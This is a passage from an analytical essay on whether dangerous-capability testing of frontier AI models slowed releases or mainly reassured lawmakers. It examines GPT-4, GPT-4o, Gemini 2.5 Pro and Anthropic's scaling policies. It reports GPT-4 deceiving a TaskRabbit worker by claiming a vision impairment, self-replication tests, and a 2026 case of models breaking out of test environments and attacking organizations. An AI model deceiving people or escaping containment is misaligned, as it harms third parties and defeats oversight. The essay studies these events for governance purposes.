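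The same clue can be strong or weak depending on what the investigator already believes. Simpson, a murder suspect, looked timid. Collier notes that this clears him if timid people never commit savage murders, but only casts some doubt on his guilt if they seldom do. Likewise, a late launch is weak evidence about testing if launches are always late, but stronger evidence if the product was ready and the company had already announced a date.

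The detective story misleads in one respect, because rival explanations do not always exclude each other, according to a 2019 addendum to Collier's article. Bennett gives the example of a sneeze, which can come from a cold and an allergy at once. Friction and reassurance can also occur together, so it is safer to test narrow claims, about one release or one bill, than to ask whether a whole account is correct.

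### Observations that fit both accounts

Much of the evidence people cite is about equally likely under either account. For example, the number of tests would rise if testing restrained companies and the industry was worried, but it would also rise if testing was cheap publicity.

Long system cards prove little for the same reason. A company can produce one whether it takes its tests seriously or only wants to appear to. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety, and adding more results would not supply that explanation.

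Counting the signatories of the 2023 White House promises or the 2026 accord doesn't help much either. Companies might sign a demanding promise because they are worried about their models, or an undemanding one because it commits them to little. The text of the promise and what the companies did afterwards are more informative.

We would expect a release after a clean result under either account, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The testers may also have failed to bring out an ability the model had, as with GPT-3. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

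### Observations that favor one account

Other observations are more useful because the two accounts lead to different expectations.

| Observation | Expect this if testing mainly caused friction | Expect this if testing mainly reassured |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a bad result | The company delays the launch, narrows access or adds costly safeguards | The company launches on schedule and describes the risk as manageable |
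| Capability thresholds as models approach them | They stay put or tighten, and the promised safeguards arrive | They loosen, or the company redefines what counts as reaching them |
| When tests finish | Early enough before launch to change the plan | In the last few days, or after launch |
| What internal documents say | Staff argue about results and change plans because of them | The date is already fixed, and staff discuss tests as publicity |
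| What officials cite | Particular test results, when proposing a law | The existence of testing, when declining to propose one |
| Companies or countries that test more, compared with those that test less | Slower releases with stronger safeguards, and law at least as strong | Releases just as fast, and weaker or later law |

The company's response to a bad result is probably the most useful of these observations, because a good result doesn't require the company to give anything up. The response is useful evidence only if the company does give something up, as when it loses sales by postponing a launch or annoys customers with a filter that blocks innocent questions. An extra paragraph in a system card is weak evidence because it takes only an afternoon to write.

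Thresholds matter because companies largely decide for themselves what counts as a bad result. An honest company might well revise a threshold, since nobody knew in 2023 exactly which abilities would turn out to be dangerous. It would be more suspicious if a company loosened a threshold only once a model came close to it. If the company explained the same change a year before any model came close, the change would be weak evidence for either account.

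The timing of tests is mostly useful for ruling out their influence on a launch, not for confirming it. Tests that finish after a launch cannot have shaped the decision to launch, although they can still lead to restrictions later. Even if tests finish a month before the launch, the company may have ignored the results.

Internal documents could settle many of these arguments, but outsiders rarely see them. The documents that become public probably overrepresent bad episodes, because they tend to emerge through lawsuits, leaks and legislative inquiries, which usually follow trouble. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company might say it delayed a model for safety when the delay had another cause.

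Officials' explanations have a similar problem, because an official may decide to propose or reject a law first and look for a respectable reason afterwards. Barnett and Thiergart argue that test results can serve as "coordination points for governance decisions", meaning evidence that people on different sides of a debate can all refer to. If so, officials who propose laws should cite particular results. An official's explanation would be more convincing if the official had changed position after seeing a result, or had given the same reason in private.

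Comparisons between companies get closest to what King and Lenox did. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 article from the research group FAR.AI, DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model either, and another Chinese company, Alibaba, reported only basic evaluations of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards on. If testing causes friction, these companies should have released models faster or with weaker safeguards than OpenAI and Anthropic. But they work under different laws and let anyone download these models' files, so testing would not be the only explanation for a difference. They may also have run tests they did not report.

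Comparing countries is harder still. The European Union has a stronger AI law than Britain, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before the current kind of testing began. It would be better to compare one company or legislature before and after it started relying on tests, although competition and public opinion would also have changed.

### Combining the evidence

A case will often contain evidence for both accounts. Likelihood ratios can combine that evidence if one treats the accounts as rivals by asking which effect was larger. The numbers in this example are invented.

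Suppose a reader starts with no opinion, so the odds of friction to reassurance are 1 to 1. A company then postpones a launch after a bad result. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if friction was the larger effect and a 20% chance if reassurance was, so it is three times likelier under friction. Next, an official shelves a bill and cites the company's testing. The reader gives this a 30% chance under friction and 60% under reassurance, so it is twice as likely under reassurance. Multiplying gives

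1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5

The odds are now 1.5 to 1 in favor of friction, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

This conclusion is modest, even with two fairly good pieces of evidence, and it is fragile. If the postponement were only twice as likely under friction, the two observations would cancel out, returning the reader to 50%. With the original likelihoods, a reader who started at 2 to 1 in favor of reassurance would end at 0.75 to 1, or about 43%. The arithmetic can't settle such disagreements, but it shows whether people disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand.

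The method goes wrong when several observations have a common cause. Suppose the company announces its delay in a blog post, and then two newspapers and an evaluator repeat the announcement. Counting these as four observations, each three times as likely under friction, gives odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ½ = 40.5, or a probability of about 98%. But the newspapers and the evaluator would have repeated the blog post whether or not it was accurate. As Bennett explains, evidence adds nothing when other evidence fully determines it, so the probability is still 60%.

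Partial overlap is more common and easier to miss. Suppose the company also adds a new filter, which on its own would be three times likelier under friction. A cyberattack elsewhere in the industry might have prompted both the delay and the filter, so the multiplier should be how much likelier the filter is under friction once the delay is known. If that is 1.2, the odds are 1.8 to 1, or 64%, rather than the 4.5 to 1, or 82%, that come from multiplying by 3 again.

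### Evidence that nobody publishes

Outsiders don't see a fair sample of what happened, though all of this assumes they do. A company can postpone a launch it hasn't announced, or abandon a model that nobody outside has heard of, without outsiders noticing. Testing therefore appears to have delayed or stopped fewer releases than it did.

The ControlAI adviser knew of no launch that external evaluation had held up. How much this counts against the friction account depends on how often such delays become public. Suppose external tests delay half of launches if the friction account is true, and none if it is false. If companies announced every delay, a launch with no reported delay would halve the odds that the account is true. If they announced one delay in five, outsiders would hear of a delay in only 10% of launches even if the account were true, so a launch with no reported delay would multiply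 the odds by only 0.9.

If ten such silences were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 0.9 ten times, or by about 0.35. But they may also have a common cause. If a single confidentiality agreement covered all ten tests, as an agreement covered METR's early work, ten silences would be little more evidence than one.

Secrecy also hides evidence for the reassurance account. A company has much more reason to publicize a model it held back than a bad result it ignored. The most successful efforts to forestall regulation would leave even less evidence. If a voluntary concession keeps the public from organizing, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model, nobody drafts a bill and no official has to explain why one failed. A researcher who studies only vetoed and defeated bills will miss these cases.

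The choice of cases can also bias the result. Claude Mythos Preview is famous because Anthropic held it back, and a list of famous cases will contain more such episodes than a random list of launches. Such a list can show that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Four possible results

A verdict on any case needs to cover how testing affected releases and, separately, how it affected law, each compared with what would have happened without testing. Testing could ease a release if, for example, a clean result persuaded a nervous board, customer or minister to accept a launch they would otherwise have resisted.

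| | Law strengthened | Law weakened |
|---|---|---|
| **Releases slowed** | Tests restrain companies and also give legislators evidence or a method. The friction account is right on both counts | Companies accept real delays or safeguards, and legislators conclude that they need not act |
| **Releases eased** | Clean results smooth the way for launches, but legislators later write the testing procedure into a statute | Tests make launches look acceptable and remove the pressure for a law. The reassurance account is right on both counts |

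A case where testing changed nothing belongs in none of these cells. A case can also move between cells, for instance if a promise that delayed a bill becomes the text of a law two years later.

Anyone who places a case in the grid must also name the baseline. The invented company that launched six weeks late belongs in the top row if the baseline is no testing, but in the bottom row if the baseline is a campaign with a one-in-four chance of delaying the launch by 40 weeks.

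## Testing before the launches of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Journalists still compare those months with the days of testing that newer models get, although OpenAI spent only part of that time on dangerous capability tests. The best-known of these tests, by ARC Evals, did not cover the version OpenAI released to the public.

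### What ARC Evals tested

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. People might struggle to shut down a model that could do this. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes OpenAI's system card, describes the method. The team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then checked whether this program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

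The team also gave GPT-4 smaller tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity, or running a phishing attack (a fraudulent message that tricks someone into giving up a password) on a particular person. In the most famous task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

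GPT-4 had more human help than this story suggests. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about the team's work, Beth Barnes explained that the testers had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where its output indicated. Sometimes the testers had GPT-4 generate several possible next steps and chose the best one, or corrected facts it had made up, to see whether it would then succeed. They did this partly because they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task).

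Human help during a test makes a model look more capable than it is, while testing without fine-tuning can hide abilities that a determined user could bring out. Even with the help, GPT-4 failed at the overall task. Barnes said it could describe a phishing campaign in detail but planned to send the email before building the fake website the email was supposed to link to.

The more serious problem was that ARC's team tested several early versions of GPT-4 but did not have the final one before launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, both of which might help a model replicate itself. It also wrote that nobody could reliably judge the released model until ARC had tested that version and done its own fine-tuning.

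OpenAI put this warning deep in the system card. In the overview, it reported ARC's conclusion that "the current model is probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so". The word "probably" was fair, but "the current model" was misleading, because someone who read only the overview would think ARC had tested the released model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a paper by the same team from that December, compares the two versions. The released GPT-4 completed a few more of the team's tasks than the early version had, a small difference in the direction OpenAI had warned about.

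### What OpenAI did for seven months

OpenAI said it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching GPT-4. This work covered more than dangerous capabilities. More than 50 outside experts examined the model, in fields including fairness, education, law and economics as well as weapons and computer security. OpenAI was also training GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. On two internal measures of factual accuracy, the released version scored 19 and 29 percentage points better than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model. A company selling a chatbot would want that improvement even if it had no concerns about weapons.

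OpenAI said it took six months to launch GPT-4 partly because it was concerned that the launch would make competitors hurry and cut corners, a reason unrelated to what the model could do. It recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI launched without the further delay.

The weapons tests did affect GPT-4, however. Experts compared it with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. It was most likely to help people with no scientific training, although many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and improve its monitoring. For example, the released version refused a prompt about making a dangerous chemical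 at home, which an early version had answered.

Dangerous capability tests probably caused part of the seven-month delay before GPT-4's launch and strengthened the model's refusals on weapons. ARC's test probably added very little to the delay, since ARC found nothing that OpenAI had to fix before launch. The system card does not break down the delay by cause, so any precise figure would be a guess. OpenAI would presumably have trained the model to refuse some requests even without these tests, because its experts also found problems such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, which would have embarrassed the company within days.

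According to The Washington Times (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American senators in May 2023 that the company had spent more than six months conducting evaluations and dangerous capability testing. A senator could easily have thought that the dangerous capability tests took all six months. The testimony looks like reassurance, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI was using its tests to argue against a law, because Altman also called for regulation at the hearing.

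### GPT-4o and the one-week test

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it had promised the White House that it would test its models and had published a scaling policy. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply that policy. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of the model into one week.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush in order to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on AI's long-term risks, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

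OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but she conceded that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing had been squeezed and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report any dangerous ability that a longer test would have caught.

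The same representative said in the article that the team and the company's leaders had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Outsiders rarely learn what a company would have done after a bad result. In this case, customers would have received the earlier version, probably on the same day.

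This plan is sensible if the earlier version was safe, and OpenAI would have given something up by releasing that version, since the later one was presumably better. But with this plan in place, the final tests could hardly have delayed the launch, whatever the results. The friction account therefore does not hold for the launch date, although it might have held for the choice of version.

The testing team spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, a small sum for OpenAI, to have human evaluators in several cities ready as soon as the model was. Held also said that the company had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. That is a more substantial restriction, but Held did not attribute it to the dangerous capability tests. The testing team had warned the internal group that advises OpenAI's leaders on test results to expect little time to analyze them.

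### From a week to days

OpenAI apparently gave its next models no more testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models, with fewer resources than before (summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

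OpenAI replied that it was still prioritizing safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated scaling policy, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The reports compared these few days with six months for GPT-4, which exaggerates the decline. The six months included work on topics ranging from bias to economic forecasts. The right comparison is with the time GPT-4's testers spent on dangerous abilities, but OpenAI did not publish that figure. Automation can also shorten a test without weakening it, because a set of questions that takes a month to write can be rerun on the next model in an hour.

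But some of the work doesn't speed up this way. Studies with volunteers take as long as the volunteers need, and testers need time to think of abilities that nobody has looked for yet. OpenAI's defense that it tested "near final" models would also have applied to GPT-4, whose final version was slightly more capable than the one ARC's team had tested.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing a safety report, and called it the company's most capable model. Two earlier promises seemed to require a report. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. At a summit in 2024, Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which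 companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| April 9 | Fortune reports the apparent breach of the White House promise |
| April 16 | Google publishes an eight-page model card, its name for a system card, with a brief section on safety tests |
| April 28 | Google adds a 17-page document with results of specific tests |
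| August 29 | A campaign group publishes a letter of complaint from 60 British parliamentarians |

Google concluded in the April 28 document that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It wrote that outside testers had taken part in the testing, but did not name them.

The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, and its members emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. Former defense secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron were among those who signed, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of violating its 2024 commitments and asked it to clarify them. They also objected that Google had not disclosed whether Britain's AISI was among the outside testers. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan,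 2025) also covered the complaint.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company had given AISI the model only after the launch. One skeptic of the letter pointed out online that Google's promise to report capabilities publicly did not necessarily require it to report them on launch day. The skeptic also thought launch day was the wrong thing to argue about because, in their view, most of the risk comes from how companies use models internally.

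Google's defense based on the wording is technically reasonable but not very attractive. People could use the model for 34 days before Google explained in any detail why it thought the model was safe. If Google ran its own tests before March 25, the late report may not have affected its decision to launch. But outsiders, including AISI, lost the chance to check Google's reasoning while doing so could still make a difference, so AISI's results cannot have shaped the launch.

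Google published the first model card a week after Fortune's article. It may have done so sooner because of the bad publicity, or it may have already planned to publish on that date.

### OpenAI's emails of 2026

The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during capability tests. Business Standard carried the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organizations.

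OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. Yang Liang (2026), summarizing the Times article for the Chinese site DoNews, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognized that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

These emails are better evidence than most of what outsiders see, because executives wrote them to colleagues, not to the public. The executives put the launch date first, which fits the reassurance account. But the employees were complaining about security during the tests, not about a bad result that executives had ignored. The emails also came to light after a major incident, when reporters were looking for missed warnings. OpenAI may have other emails in which executives agreed to wait.

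In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By the end of September, it had paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). OpenAI gave up much more in these decisions than it is known to have given up over GPT-4o. However, it made them after its models had attacked real organizations, so they are weak evidence of how it would have responded to a worrying test score.

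### Did the results support the claims?

A company can spend a long time testing and still draw the wrong conclusion. The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post that criticized company test reports gave examples from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of the four biology tests it reported, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores fell short of its threshold, or what score would have reached it. (Later that year it treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached the threshold.)

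Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The only scores the company reported came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether it thought the model was worse than an expert or safe even if it was better.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and reported that it generally did better on all of them than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did not say by how much. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4.

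None of this means the models were dangerous. The critic accepted that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe in that respect, but objected that readers had to trust the companies' interpretation of the scores, which is where a company with a launch date can most easily fool itself.

The scores were often too low. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the first version on the same tasks, 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score. That gap is ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. To its credit, Google published the correction, but anyone who had relied on the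 first figure would have badly underestimated the model.

The critic thought that better testing would be expensive, but that companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. One commenter replied that companies had no reason to do this. That seems too cynical, since some companies do publish thresholds, but the commenter had a point about incentives, because a company that announces in advance which score would stop a launch can't reinterpret that score later.

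### What the companies had promised to do

Scaling policies are supposed to contain such announcements. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the policies of 12 companies (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They based 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% for a practice it did not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and less for "we may consider" than for "we will". The criteria were divided into four equally weighted groups.

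| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score any company got on each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

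The low scores are less damning than they look, because the researchers compared a new industry with ones that have had decades of practice. The bottom row is more persuasive because it shows that a company could triple the median score just by copying its competitors' existing commitments, so it is hard to argue that those commitments are impractical.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, and left themselves free to decide on important steps such as pausing development. This makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its own policy. After the July 2026 incident, safety experts told Fortune (2026) only that OpenAI's models "may have" crossed the level at which its policy called for a pause.

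xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the clearest case of a promise that gave way. The draft of its policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published the final policy without those thresholds. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. Removing a threshold just after a model has passed it is what one would expect if testing mainly reassured. xAI might have had a good reason, such as deciding that the tests measured the wrong thing, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

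The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. The researchers assessed only the written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy scores lower than one that ignores its own well-written policy. They also gave credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another project that looked at companies' wider safety practices gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

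### If nobody had run the tests

Without dangerous capability tests, GPT-4 would probably have come out somewhat earlier and with weaker refusals on weapons, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have come out when they did. The tests of the two later models could still have mattered, because the company might have held either model back if its results had been bad.

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of finding something alarming, in which case the company would wait 20 weeks (both numbers are invented). Testing then delays launches by an average of one week (0.05 × 20), even though 19 in 20 go ahead on schedule. With GPT-4o, the fallback version meant that an alarming result would have caused almost no delay. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how long the delay would have been for GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it can't be estimated from their reports, because neither company said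 which result would have stopped the launch.

The three launches aren't a fair sample either, since the public knows about GPT-4o's week of tests only because some people were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter.

It is even harder to work out what would have happened to the law. When the Post asked about GPT-4o, a White House spokesperson said President Biden had been clear that AI products must be safe before release, and that the White House expected companies to honor their voluntary commitments on testing. Biden had also said Congress needed to pass new laws. Without commitments to point to, the White House might have pushed harder for those laws, or Congress might have done nothing either way.

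The 60 British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise only because it had made one. Without that promise, they would have had to ask for a law, and whether Britain would have been better off depends on whether they would have got it.

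## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made a much more specific promise than Google did. In September 2023 it published the first scaling policy and committed to stop training or releasing new models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, it had never paused under it.

### The 2023 version

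Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its scaling policy with advice from ARC Evals (now METR). The policy covered cases in which a model directly causes a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic based these on the American system for handling dangerous germs, in which laboratories take stricter precautions with deadlier organisms.

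| Level | Dangerous abilities | Safeguards Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2 and probably its rivals in 2023) | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | A published report on each model, training to refuse harmful requests, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense. Leading experts must also try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from the finished product |
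| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined, but Anthropic would define the ASL-4 abilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic had to have safeguards against theft in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and safeguards against misuse before it released one. A bad test result could therefore stop training as well as release.

To catch a model before it became dangerous, Anthropic promised to test every three months and also each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests would give a warning early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

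Suppose the alarm is set at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model tested at 99 units would pass. The next test would come at 396 units, so the alarm would sound while the model was still well below 600. Training could then continue to about one and a half times 396 units while the testers finished their work.

If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and that level's safeguards against theft were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If it decided that the test had been too sensitive, it could write a new one and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would tightly restrict access to the model's files and consider deleting them.

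These were serious promises, and Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that a competitor's dangerous model would not justify releasing one of its own. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

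But Anthropic's own staff would decide whether a test had been too sensitive. The company's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

### What people predicted in 2023

Nobody in the debate that autumn thought that one company's policy would be enough. They disagreed about what would follow from it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had developed the idea with ARC Evals, thought that very good scaling policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of danger to appear before a catastrophe, and he expected companies with such policies to respond by improving their safeguards or pausing. But he did not think the policies could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would properly oversee those that did. He expected them to make regulation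 easier by giving governments existing practices to copy, and would have had serious reservations about them if he had expected them to make it harder. He also worried that the word "responsible" might give people a false sense of security.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, described a more ambitious plan. Companies would commit to stop at certain levels of ability, and governments would see that the system worked and make it law. Researchers would learn to understand models' inner workings well enough to show that they were safe before models became able to take control from people. If the researchers failed, the law would hold the companies back until they succeeded.

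Hubinger considered this a better kind of pause than the immediate one that campaigners wanted, partly because companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. That is a good reason to ask for promises early, but also a reason to expect companies to resist keeping them once doing so means giving up present profits.

A critic who worked on technical standards for AI expected scaling policies to do harm by default. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs whose cores should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic, by contrast, had not said what chance of catastrophe it would accept, so nobody could check whether its thresholds were strict enough. The critic predicted that companies would promote a weak version of the idea to governments, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would hurt them in an international race. The critic also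 expected policymakers to accept the weak version because they would struggle to tell it from a strong one.

The critic also objected to an exception that ARC Evals had suggested, which would let a cautious company continue if reckless ones were racing ahead. The critic's reason was that every company believes it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the exception. One of Hubinger's readers predicted that a company deciding for itself when to pause would face the same competitive pressure that had made it hurry.

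### The exception grows

Anthropic's exception for reckless competitors was narrow at first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, traces how it widened.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
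| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it judged that the benefits justified the risks. For its most capable models, it promised to delay only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors could show that they had contained the risk and it could not yet match them |

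Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. Anthropic said it had completed its latest tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. This explanation is plausible, and the three-day delay hardly matters.

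In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. That May it narrowed a security requirement shortly before switching on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Over the same period it added thresholds, such as for models that could speed up AI research, so the policy did not simply get weaker. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy at the start as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

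### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the steps by which it had originally hoped the policy would reduce risk and judged how each had gone.

Anthropic had hoped that its scaling policy would force its staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies would copy it. Both hopes largely came true. Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and found it could run them at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies.

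Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

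Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards. That was sensible, but a company's doubts about its own model give a minister little reason to impose costs on the whole industry.

Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone. But it wrote that governments had moved slowly and begun to put competitiveness and growth first. RAND, an American research organization, had judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

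#### What became a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of a large research team.

For such models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, however well resourced, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model has acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, complete records of its AI development that AI systems will search for problems, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published reports. A company could keep all of these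 promises and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use.

In return, Anthropic promised more information. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that set goals and graded its progress on them. It must obtain an outside review only if a report both covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

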